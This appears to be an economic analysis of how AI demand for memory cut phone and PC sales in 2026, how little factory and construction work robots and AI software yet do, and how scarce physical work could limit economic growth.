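AI companies can pay more for memory than phone and PC makers can, so consumers have borne much of the shortage. On 2 December, the market researcher IDC estimated that phone shipments would fall 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and PC shipments 13.9%, to 255 million, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC attributes the declines mainly to the memory shortage and says long-term contracts and AI orders take up about half of memory makers' available capacity.

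IDC changed its 2026 phone forecasts a lot during the year. The forecasts in the table come from *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch* (Kundu, 2026), *Memory shortage to ravage smartphone sales* (IT-Online, 2026), Mediasat, and *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 |
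|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% to −5.2% | – |
| Around the start of March 2026 | −12.9% | +14%, to $523 |
| Late May 2026 | −13.9% | – |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6%, to $581 |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | +28.7%, to $586 |

The December figure should be close, because most of the year is over. The drop was steeper in the third quarter, when shipments fell 22% to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Forecasts for 2027 are much less certain. In March, IDC expected shipments to recover by 2%, but it now expects them to fall a further 12.6%, to 953 million phones.

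Higher memory costs affect buyers of cheap phones the most. If the memory in a $150 phone costs $20, the memory in a $1,000 phone costs $60, and both costs triple, passing on only the extra cost would raise the price of the cheap phone by $40, or 27%, and the expensive one by $120, or 12%. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, partly because price increases move some models across the $200 line.

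The same shift makes the average price misleading, because the average rises when people stop buying cheap phones, even if no model gets more expensive. IDC's figures imply that total spending on phones rose by about 10% in 2026 while the number sold fell 14%.

Poorer regions depend most on cheap phones. In its spring forecast, IDC expected phone shipments to fall most in the Middle East and Africa, by 20.6%, and described phones under $100 as "permanently uneconomical". About 171 million people a year had been buying one. Apple is much better protected. iPhone shipments are expected to fall only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

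Higher memory prices are only part of the reason PC sales are falling. In April Microsoft expected its Windows revenue from PC makers to fall by almost a fifth in the following quarter. It attributed about six percentage points each to a strong previous year (when support for Windows 10 was ending), to PC makers running down their stocks, and to higher prices caused by memory. When stocks fell later in the year, Windows revenue dropped 27% in a quarter. IDC expects PC shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027, to the lowest total since 2005. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that even a cooler AI boom might not bring much relief.

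Other buyers have faced similar problems. Kundu reported early in the year that graphics cards, solid-state drives and hard disks had become more expensive, that many people expected Nintendo to raise the price of its Switch 2 console, and that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029.

The memory freed by lower phone sales adds little to AI computing power. The phone market shrank by about 180 million phones in 2026. If each phone had held 4 gigabytes of DRAM, together they would have used 720 million gigabytes. HBM takes about three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, so the same wafers could make 240 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 830,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each B300 has roughly three times the computing power of an H100, so those chips would add about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of estimated 2026 sales. If the missing phones had held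 twice as much memory, the gain would be about 15%, still far less than AI companies need to keep doubling their compute every year.

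## How much factory work do AI and robots do?

The shortages of memory, chips and transformers would ease sooner if AI made factories more productive, but there is little sign yet that it has. Conventional industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms that repeat programmed movements, do nearly all the work that robots do in factories. A minority of plants use AI software to inspect parts, plan maintenance and schedule production. General-purpose robots, which learn tasks from examples and are often shaped like people, are mostly still in trials.

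### Conventional industrial robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and had 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The stock grew by about 410,000 (9%), so factories must have retired roughly 190,000 older robots.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
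|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024. Worldwide installations rose by about the same number, so the total for the rest of the world hardly changed.

The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Germany has 469 and Singapore 873. If we assume that each robot does the work of three people, since it can run for several shifts, robots would do about 4% of the combined work of people and robots worldwide, 12% in Germany and 21% in Singapore. This calculation leaves out ordinary machinery such as presses and conveyor belts, which does far more work than robots.

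Robots are concentrated in a few industries. US carmakers installed 13,500 of the country's 38,000 new robots in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). An engineer has to program each movement of a conventional arm and build fixtures that hold every part in an exact position. A workshop that changes its product every week can't spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of similar items the way a car plant can.

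AI could lower this cost. The federation expects machine vision and easier programming to open up new uses for robots, but it forecasts steady growth in installations, with a 9% rise to 655,000 in 2026 and then about 7% a year to 806,000 in 2029. The number of robots in factories took about seven years to double, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles in about nine months.

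### AI software in factories

Factories use AI software to spot defects in photographs of parts, predict when a machine will fail, plan production and forecast sales. Few American manufacturers had adopted it by the end of 2025. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and until that November it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), finds that this change raised reported use in manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. That implies a rise from about 5% of manufacturers to about 12%.

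The 5% figure is the better guide to factory work, because the 12% figure includes companies that use AI only for tasks such as marketing. Across all industries, 19.8% of businesses used AI at the start of May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses that use AI are most likely to use it in sales and marketing (52%) and least likely to use it in areas such as production, distribution and sourcing.

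Manufacturing workers use generative AI much more than those figures suggest. Allen reports that the share using it at work rose by 14.5 points, or 58%, in the year to November 2025. It must therefore have reached about 40%, close to the 41% for all workers. But manufacturing workers include engineers, buyers and office staff, and the most common use of generative AI across the economy is writing and editing.

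AI has replaced little work so far. About 10% of American businesses that use AI said it had taken over a task from an employee, and 16% said it had replaced other software or equipment, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

An earlier survey found more AI in factories, with 22.8% of about 28,500 American plants using some form of it in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). This doesn't mean that use has fallen since, because the earlier survey covered plants instead of companies, included many large ones, and asked about specific tools that managers might otherwise forget, such as machine vision in a production line. But many of those plants used AI very little, and the figure drops to around 8% when weighted by how much of the work relied on it.

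### What AI did to productivity in American plants

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that factories that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first. The researchers linked the 2021 survey to Census data on each plant's output, workers, equipment and management. They then scored each plant's AI use on an index and compared otherwise similar plants. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs.

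The true loss could be larger, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt new technology, which would make AI look better than it is. To correct for this, the researchers compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't. They assumed that this answer affects productivity only through its effect on AI use. On that assumption, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use cut productivity by about 44%.

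That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, and it is implausibly large for a typical factory. The assumption behind it may also fail, because a manager at a struggling plant may not mention AI skills when other problems are more urgent. The method would then wrongly attribute the effects of those problems to AI. The 1.33% loss is a more reasonable estimate for an ordinary plant, though it too could be partly due to differences the researchers couldn't measure.

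The losses seem to come from disruption. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets and the causes of faults. A system that learns by trial and error can also reduce output directly, because some of the machine settings it tries are worse than the old ones.

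Plants that adopted AI early and survived did better later. Among younger plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021, or roughly half a percent a year. Greater AI use was also associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector fell 1.5%. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a productivity J-curve. The comparison leaves out plants that closed, so it somewhat overstates the gains.

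These effects are too small to raise national output much. If plants that make a quarter of all factory goods used AI and each became 4% more productive, the whole sector would gain 1%. The data end in 2022, before companies had language models that can write control software or help with design, so newer tools may do better. In 2021, plant managers most often named cost and the lack of an obvious use as barriers, and better models could reduce both. But factories would still have to reorganise their work around the software, which caused the early losses.

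### How many humanoid robots are working?

Makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to Omdia's figures in Ngo (2026), *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*. Shipments have grown very fast since then, but estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
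| Omdia | 2025 | about 13,000 worldwide |
| Smart Analytics Global | first half of 2026 | about 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | first half of 2026 | over 22,000 worldwide |
| Chinese industry body | first half of 2026 | over 40,000 from China |
| Counterpoint | first nine months of 2026 | over 38,000 worldwide |

For humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) gives the lowest estimate and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the highest. The industry body's count may include small consumer models or robots still with dealers. *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports Counterpoint's nine-month total. Two independent researchers' estimates are close, so the best estimate for the half-year is about 20,000.

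Few of these humanoid robots went to factories. Counterpoint estimates that 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing therefore got about 2,900 humanoids in those six months, while factories probably installed more than 300,000 conventional robots.

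TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" probably includes robots that greet visitors. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Vedomosti reported that industrial use was still mostly experimental in the third quarter.

Company targets are much larger than anything yet delivered:

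| Maker | Made or shipped | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | several hundred a week in September 2026 | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |
| Figure and Agility | 150–500 each in 2025 | – |
| AgiBot | 5,168 in 2025; 8,400–9,700 in the first half of 2026 | – |
| Unitree | about 5,900 in the first half of 2026 | – |
| All Chinese makers | about 19,000 to over 40,000 in the first half of 2026 | over 100,000 in 2026 |

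The figures for Figure and Agility come from Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, and the Chinese target comes from Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. By Counterpoint's figures, Chinese makers would have to ship about 62,000 robots in the last quarter to meet the target, nearly four times as many as in the third, but by the industry body's figures they were on course by June.

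*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla makes several hundred robots a week, that their hands break, and that suppliers can't keep up. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, Tesla has to raise output 40- to 67-fold in about fifteen months to reach Musk's goal of 20,000 a week. In October, Tesla said that its Fremont line had made its first production-quality robots, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (ETV Bharat, 2026), so the earlier ones were probably for testing and training. Tesla gave no unit count, as *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (iProfesional) notes, and plans its first deliveries to other companies for late 2027.

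### Fifteen humanoids in a bearing factory

At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, 15 Kuavo humanoid robots from Leju Robotics load and move parts at 15 workstations. They handle more than ten types of part with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

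A worker who loads a part every 15 seconds for 2,000 hours a year loads 480,000 parts. To match that, a robot would have to run for 13 to 15 hours every day of the year. After a year, the Kuavos had run for only about 1,000 hours and had helped to make more than 60,000 parts. If the 1,000 hours is for each robot, each ran for less than three hours a day. If it is the total for all 15, each ran for only about 67 hours in the year.

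Fixed robotic arms can finish a cycle in as little as 10 seconds, so a factory that always makes the same part has no reason to buy a humanoid. ZhaoFeng argues that humanoids are more flexible. Smaller manufacturers change products often, and a conventional arm can't simply carry on after a tool change, so people still load the machines. Conventional arms also struggle with soft packages. Even at their present speed, humanoids could be useful outside working hours. ZhaoFeng is looking at having them calibrate the line then, which could free two to three hours of production time a day.

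### Why physical work is harder to automate than software

**Training data is scarce.** Language models learned from text that people had put online, but there is no similar record of how much force a hand uses to pick up an oily bearing. City News Service reports that training a general-purpose robot model takes tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, and that only about 500,000 usable hours exist. The requirement is a rough guess, since nobody has trained a model that does every kind of factory work. If it is roughly right, the robotics industry needs at least 20 times as much data as it has.

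Simulation provides only part of the training data that factory robots need. City News Service reports that simulated data can bring a robot model to a score of 30 to 60, and practice on real robots in training centres can bring it to about 80. Only data from the production line, with its oil stains, changing light and misplaced parts, raised the success rate above 98%. When the Kuavo robots arrived at ZhaoFeng, they couldn't hold parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps.

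**Small failure rates add up.** At 35 to 40 seconds a cycle, a robot that succeeds 98% of the time fails about twice an hour, and 15 of them fail nearly 30 times an hour. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, it would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time, which means cutting its failures 15-fold. It is worse when a part goes through several stations in turn:

chance that every step succeeds = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)

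If a robot's task has 15 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, only 74% of parts get through without help. At 99.9% per step, 98.5% do. A coding agent also makes mistakes, but it can run the program, see the error and try again at almost no cost. A robot that drops a part may damage it or stop the line, and a person has to fix the problem.

**Testing a robot's reliability is slow.** To be 95% sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need to see about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 37.5 seconds each, that takes 31 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts, or 13 days of nonstop work. Fifteen robots could finish within a day, but the company has to buy and maintain all of them, whereas a software company can run thousands of tests at once on rented computers. Engineers have to repeat much of the testing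 whenever they change the model or redesign the hand.

**Hardware wears out.** Elon Musk has said Tesla still has to make some Optimus parts more durable, and the hands are the hardest part to design. Musk has suggested a price of around $20,000, which Tesla has not confirmed. If a robot at that price lasts 10,000 hours, it costs $2 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it lasts only 1,000 hours, it costs $20 an hour. A robot that works at 40% of a person's speed needs 2.5 hours to do what a person does in one, so that work would cost $5 or $50. Whether humanoids are cheaper than people therefore depends more on how long they last than on their purchase price.

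These problems limit humanoids to simple work for now. City News Service expects it to take at least eight more years before they can do wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car factories. Conventional robot arms already do most of the welding and painting, so the delay hardly matters there, but the cables used in wiring are floppy and people still install them by hand.

### Could this change quickly?

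The data shortage could end sooner than the other problems. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks and send what they learn back to the model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. If each robot practised for 3,000 hours a year, they would produce 30 to 60 million hours of data annually, 60 to 120 times what exists today. Tesla would need roughly five to fifteen months to build that many robots at its September rate, and less if production rises as planned.

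Such practice seems to work. At ZhaoFeng, robots that couldn't grip a bearing learned to do it reliably in a dirty, busy factory, and the same method should work for other parts. Galbot's robots in Chinese pharmacies have gone from a pilot to daily use, and Counterpoint expects more industrial pilots to become large deployments in the second half of 2026. Hardware is also getting cheaper, at least for simple models. PrimeBOT sells its personal robots from about $3,000 and had made 10,000 of them by early November. Investors are shifting money from complete humanoids to hands, touch sensors and robot models, where most of the remaining difficulties are.

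However, practice on one task may not teach a robot another. Lambert reports that Optimus still fails when a task differs from those it trained on. In self-driving, a large fleet helped Tesla but did not make its system reliable quickly. Millions of its cars have been sending it driving data for years, yet Tesla still calls its main driving system "supervised", and its robotaxis had driven only about 2 million miles without supervision by October 2026. But Tesla said that those unsupervised miles had grown eightfold in a single quarter, so use can spread very fast once a machine is reliable enough.

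Counterpoint's half-year total for humanoid shipments was nearly four times that of a year earlier. If factories take about 5,700 humanoids in 2026 and that number quadruples every year, they will take about 23,000 in 2027, 90,000 in 2028 and 365,000 in 2029. That would be almost half the number of conventional robots that the International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install in 2029.

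The forecast that TechNode reports has much slower growth, from 60,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or a factor of 1.7 each year. If manufacturing still took 13% of them, factories would get about 65,000 in 2030. Until a factory shows that humanoids can work full shifts at close to human speed, this forecast seems more likely than repeated quadrupling. Even quadrupling each year would put only about 29,000 humanoids in factories by the end of 2027, too few to do much about shortages of chips and electrical equipment before 2028.

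## How much building work do AI and robots do?

Robots do even less of the work on building sites than in factories. They mark out floors, drill holes and tie reinforcing steel on some projects, but people do nearly everything else, including the electrical and cooling work that delays data centres. Developers built data centres faster in 2025, mostly by repeating standard designs and buying more of the parts ready-made.

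### Fifty years without progress

The average American construction worker produced about 40% less in 2020 than in 1970, according to *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022). The paper uses the national accounts to divide the industry's real value added (its output minus the materials and services it buys, adjusted for price changes) by its number of full-time-equivalent workers. Construction productivity grew faster than productivity in the whole economy until the late 1960s, then fell by about 1% a year for half a century.

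Bad price data could produce a false decline in construction productivity, because a price index that rises too fast makes real output look too small. From 1970 to 2020, the official construction index rose 5.47% a year while prices in the whole economy rose 3.37%, so construction became about 2.7 times as expensive relative to overall prices. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the economy-wide index instead, measured construction productivity grew nearly as fast as productivity elsewhere.

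However, they found little that could have pushed construction prices up so fast. Material prices rose at about the same rate as other prices, wages grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the whole economy, and profit margins barely changed. So either builders needed more labour and materials for each building, or the index doesn't capture improvements in quality.

Counting homes completed per worker measures productivity without relying on the price index. Workers in single-family homebuilding completed an average of 2.63 homes each per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes got bigger, so floor area per worker still rose 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy.

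Floor area doesn't capture quality improvements such as better insulation or wiring. *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh, 2025) cites an estimate by Garcia and Molloy, which suggests that missing these improvements lowered measured productivity growth by at most 0.5 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated?* makes a larger correction, from a decline of 1.0% a year between 1990 and 2024 to one of 0.3%. Productivity has therefore probably been flat or slightly falling, which is still very poor given fifty years of new technology. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) reports that 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of work in 1962 and takes about 86.5 today.

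Recent data show no sign that construction productivity is improving. *Construction Briefs Jan 2026 Data Update* (2026) reports that the volume of US construction fell 4% in the first ten months of 2025 while jobs rose 0.5%, so output per job fell by more than 4%. Much of that drop may come from firms keeping workers through a slump, so it is weak evidence for or against an effect of technology.

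### Why construction stopped improving

One explanation for construction's stagnant productivity is local land-use rules. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that the number of homes built per worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell steeply. They argue that stricter rules then made it hard to get large projects approved, so developers built small ones, which supported only small firms. A small firm can't spread the cost of new methods over many buildings. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the work, which has the same title, areas with stricter rules have smaller and less productive builders, and manufacturers spend at least ten times as large a share of revenue on research as construction companies do.

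D'Amico and colleagues calculate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. This assumes that half of the observed link between size and productivity is causal, a share nobody has measured.

Canadian data make the 60% look optimistic. *Firm size and labour productivity growth in Canadian residential construction* (Watt, Gu and ab Iorwerth, 2026) found that output per worker fell 37.3% between 2001 and 2023, with declines among firms of every size. Larger firms' share of the industry grew, but this helped very little because they were only slightly more productive than smaller ones. But "larger" here means 20 workers or more, so the data don't show how productive homebuilders the size of car companies would be.

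Goldman Sachs estimates that tighter regulation has cut US construction's productivity growth by 0.7 points a year since the 1960s, nearly cancelling a gain of 0.8 points from technology. Other industries gained 1 to 1.3 points from technology. By these estimates, removing the rules would raise construction's productivity growth a lot but still leave it behind other industries.

Potter puts more weight on the nature of the work. American builders complete around 1 million single-family homes a year, while Americans buy about 15 million cars. Each home stands on a different plot, with its own slope, soil and utility connections, and must satisfy one of roughly 20,000 permitting authorities. Builders rarely repeat a process often enough to perfect it, as carmakers do. Carmakers' output rose from 4.8 cars per worker in 1939 to about 25 in 2020, according to the NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction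 Productivity*.

Both explanations apply less to data centres. Their developers build on a huge scale and can use the same design at many sites, so data-centre construction can probably improve faster than the industry's overall record suggests.

### What robots do on sites

Before other work can start on a bare concrete floor, crews mark where the walls, pipes and cables will go. Dusty Robotics sells a robot, the FieldPrinter, that drives across the floor and prints these marks from the digital plan. The company's *How Many Labor Hours Does Construction Layout Take?* (2026) describes the best evidence on the robot, a peer-reviewed study of an eight-storey medical building in Los Angeles. The robot printed the marks for four trades in one pass, and layout took 824 hours of labour instead of about 2,500, a saving of 68%.

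The work finished only 18% sooner, in 79 working days instead of 97. The robot ran for six hours or more on 48% of its working days, because of bad weather, other work in the way and waiting for other trades. The contractors estimated the figures for manual work, and both Dusty and the builder supplied data, so the real saving may differ.

Other layout figures come mostly from Dusty's customers:

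| Job | Reported effect of the robot | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical building, about 350,000 square feet | 68% fewer labour hours, 18% fewer days | peer-reviewed study |
| Hospital tower, 272,000 square feet | over 3,000 hours saved, two weeks off a five-month layout schedule | the maker, citing its customer |
| Alston Construction projects | from 15 days with four people to 5 days with one | the maker, citing its customer |
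| Data centre room, 15,000 square feet | 784 hours saved | the maker, citing its customer |

The data centre claim seems to be a best case. The customer said the job used to take 20 people up to a week and now took two people one day. Twenty people working five eight-hour days work 800 hours in total, and subtracting the two people's 16 hours gives exactly 784. So the claim assumes the old method would have taken the full week.

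Layout is also a tiny part of a building project. If the medical building took as much labour per square foot as a house, the whole project took about 300,000 hours. Layout by hand would have been 0.8% of that, and the robot saved a little over half a percent of the total hours. Layout's true share was probably smaller, since a medical building is more complicated than a house.

Dusty Robotics' *The Layout Robot That Prints Your Full BIM Model* reports more than 300 million square feet of layout printed so far in over 1,000 buildings. If every square foot saved as much labour as in Los Angeles, the total saving would be about 1.4 million hours, or one year's work for roughly 700 people, in an industry that employs millions of Americans.

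Drilling is a more promising job for robots in data centres, because a single data centre needs thousands of nearly identical holes to bolt rows of server racks to the floor. That repetition suits a robot much better than the drilling in an ordinary office building. In January 2026 the toolmaker DeWalt and August Robotics announced a robot that reads the positions of the holes from the building plans and, they say, drills them to within about 3 millimetres (Oitzman, 2026).

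Other machines tie reinforcing bars together with wire, or move earth with little or no help from a driver. Caputo, Ammar and Johnson (2024), in *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout*, describe both as ways to save labour on repetitive work but did not measure either. Self-driving earthmovers can't shorten a data centre project by much. At Meta's fastest site in 2025, only eight weeks passed between the first land clearing and the first structures.

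Robots have made the least progress in welding, pipefitting and wiring, where data centres need the most help. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory tried using robots to put studs, insulation, finishes and electrical fixtures into a simple prototype wall. Their paper, *Robotics for Systems Integration in Buildings*, explains that this kind of work often needs specialised robots and custom tools because some parts are stiff and others bend. Building a complete cooling system is much harder than building their wall, because the pipes have to fit around what other trades have already installed.

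Robots on construction sites also lift heavy blocks, help masons lay bricks, and walk around taking pictures. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) reports that no humanoid robot was working on a construction site by August 2026.

### Why sites are hard for robots

**Short runs.** A contractor has to bring the robot in, charge it and store it, and may even need to put up scaffolding for it, as Sukel (2025) reports. A robot therefore only saves time if the job is long enough:

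shortest job worth automating = set-up time × speed-up / (speed-up − 1)

A robot that takes four hours to set up and then works twice as fast as a crew would save time only on jobs that take the crew more than eight hours. With the same set-up time, a robot ten times as fast as the crew would save time only on jobs longer than about four and a half hours. If the set-up took half an hour, a robot twice as fast would save time on any job longer than an hour. For small jobs, quick set-up therefore matters much more than speed. Caputo and colleagues tested a layout robot from HP in a room of 9 square metres, and concluded that waiting and technical problems can make some jobs take longer than they would by hand.

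**Changing surroundings.** A factory robot works in the same place every day, but on a building site whole rooms or floors can appear within days, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out, so a robot's map soon goes out of date. People also leave materials in the robot's way. At the Los Angeles building, the robot couldn't reach about 1% of each floor, and workers marked those areas by hand.

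Plumbers, electricians and other trades usually work for separate subcontractors, and each often has to wait for another to finish. In *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation*, a feature from the Singapore government agency JTC, a robot supplier attributes 80% of the problem to waiting and poor communication. The supplier has an interest in blaming the site rather than its robots, but the Los Angeles study found much the same thing.

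**Inspection and liability.** If a wall ends up in the wrong place, somebody has to pay to move it. The contractor JE Dunn got four trades to share one robot-printed layout on the condition that each trade check its own marks, and this checking uses up some of the time saved. New materials and building systems usually need laboratory tests before architects and engineers will specify them. Potter notes that rules allowing tall buildings made from large timber beams took more than ten years to enter the US model building code.

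### What software does

AI software is more likely than robots to spread quickly, because it is used in the office. It can find mistakes and delays early by comparing the digital plan with site photos taken by drones and walking robots. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* argues that this reduces rework, but gives no measured saving.

Software might also be able to prepare the digital plans. In Los Angeles, engineers spent about five working days per floor combining the four trades' plans into one file without conflicts. This added 204 hours of office work, which the 68% saving already accounts for. If software did most of this work, robots would become worthwhile on smaller buildings.

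Software can draft a permit application faster, but it can do little to shorten the public part of the process. New Mexico's environment department received about 7,155 comments on the first applications for Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus for OpenAI, and ordered a hearing, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. AI could help officials sort the comments, but they would still have to schedule the hearing, and objectors would still want to speak.

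### Prefabrication and the New Jersey data centre

Prefabrication avoids many of the difficulties of site work by moving it into a factory, but it has disappointed in housing. Factories supplied about a third of new American homes at the peak around 1960–70 and now supply 5%, according to Goldman Sachs. Potter explains that a prefabricated building needs extra structure to survive the journey and extra connectors to join the pieces, and that a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. Transport should matter less for data centres, since a truckload of electrical equipment is worth far more than a truckload of wall panels.

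Prefabrication worked well for the shell of Nebius's New Jersey data centre, but the first 50 megawatts still took ten or eleven months instead of the promised four. The developer, DataOne, used precast materials and made many parts off-site. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute two months of the delay to late deliveries from a few suppliers. The other four or five months seem to have gone mostly on installing and testing the electrical and cooling systems. The first cooling units reached the roof only in September 2025, six months after the announcement.

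A fast shell wasn't enough because fit-out also takes months. If a data centre takes 12 months to build and another 5 to fit out, cutting the building work to 3 months shortens the project from 17 months to 8. Fit-out then takes more than 60% of the total time, up from about 30%, so speeding up the shell further would save little. Developers would also have to prefabricate the cooling and power systems, and those would have to arrive on time.

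This was DataOne's first data centre in the United States, so a more experienced developer might have avoided some of the delay. The project was still fast by the industry's standards, so prefabrication probably saved time compared with ordinary construction, though much less than DataOne had promised.

### How data centres got faster in 2025

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects due to open in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts. SynMax used weekly satellite images to date each project's land clearing, first structure and completion. It found that the median time from first structure to operation was five months shorter than before, and that the largest projects were often at least as fast as smaller ones.

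SynMax credits three changes: standard modular designs, tighter supply chain control, and temporary structures that let companies install chips before the permanent building is ready. The most extreme example is Meta, which in 2025 put AI chips in large climate-controlled tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules, while the concrete walls of the permanent buildings were still curing. One of these projects was the fastest in the sample.

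But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company. This is plausible, but the review doesn't give separate build times for tents, precast shells and conventional buildings, so it doesn't show how much time each method saves. SynMax also excludes the tents from its median as outliers, partly because they have a higher risk of operating problems, so the five-month gain must come from more ordinary projects.

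The size of that gain is uncertain. SynMax describes it in one place as an improvement on its historical data and in another as the gap between 2025 results and older planning assumptions, which may have been too cautious. SynMax also excludes extreme delays from the median. Its figures measure time, not labour, so some projects may have finished sooner because developers paid for more workers and longer shifts, which is likely given the higher pay at data centres.

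Still, half of the reported gain would be two and a half months, or about 15% of a 17-month project. A layout robot that cuts two weeks from one task shortens the project by at most 3%, and only if every later task can start two weeks earlier.

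## How much can the economy grow if some inputs stay scarce?

AI answers are getting much cheaper every year, while robots still do little physical work. If that continues, the economy will have plenty of cheap cognitive work but not much more physical work, such as building, wiring and machine-tending. Economists disagree about how fast output could then grow. Some expect AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while others think the economy could grow more than 30% a year. They disagree mainly about how easily cheap work can replace scarce work, and whether any work will stay scarce.

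### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity rises much faster in some industries than in others, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a programmer and an electrician both earn $50 an hour, and new tools make the programmer ten times as productive. Software gets much cheaper. The electrician still wires the same number of rooms in an hour, but employers have to raise electricians' pay to keep them from moving to better-paid jobs, so wiring gets more expensive. If people can't do without wiring and don't want ten times as much software, they spend a growing share of their money on wiring.

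The economy's growth rate is roughly the average of each industry's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If half of all spending goes to an industry growing 10% a year and the rest goes to industries that don't grow, the economy grows 5%. If the fast industry's share falls to 10%, its growth adds only one percentage point. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that farming and manufacturing have had fast productivity growth and a shrinking share of GDP. They expect the same to apply to AI, so that growth would depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

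Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad parts of the economy and raise living standards a lot while cost disease holds down overall growth. In the example, people have far more software than before, even though total output grows slowly.

### The substitution formula

Economists often describe the limit with a formula that combines two kinds of work:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r]^(1/r)

Y is total output, X is output from work that AI does well, and Z is physical work. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much X matters relative to Z. The number r sets how easily X and Z can replace each other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). If the price of X falls 1% relative to the price of Z, buyers raise the ratio of X to Z by 0.5% when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 2% when it is 2.

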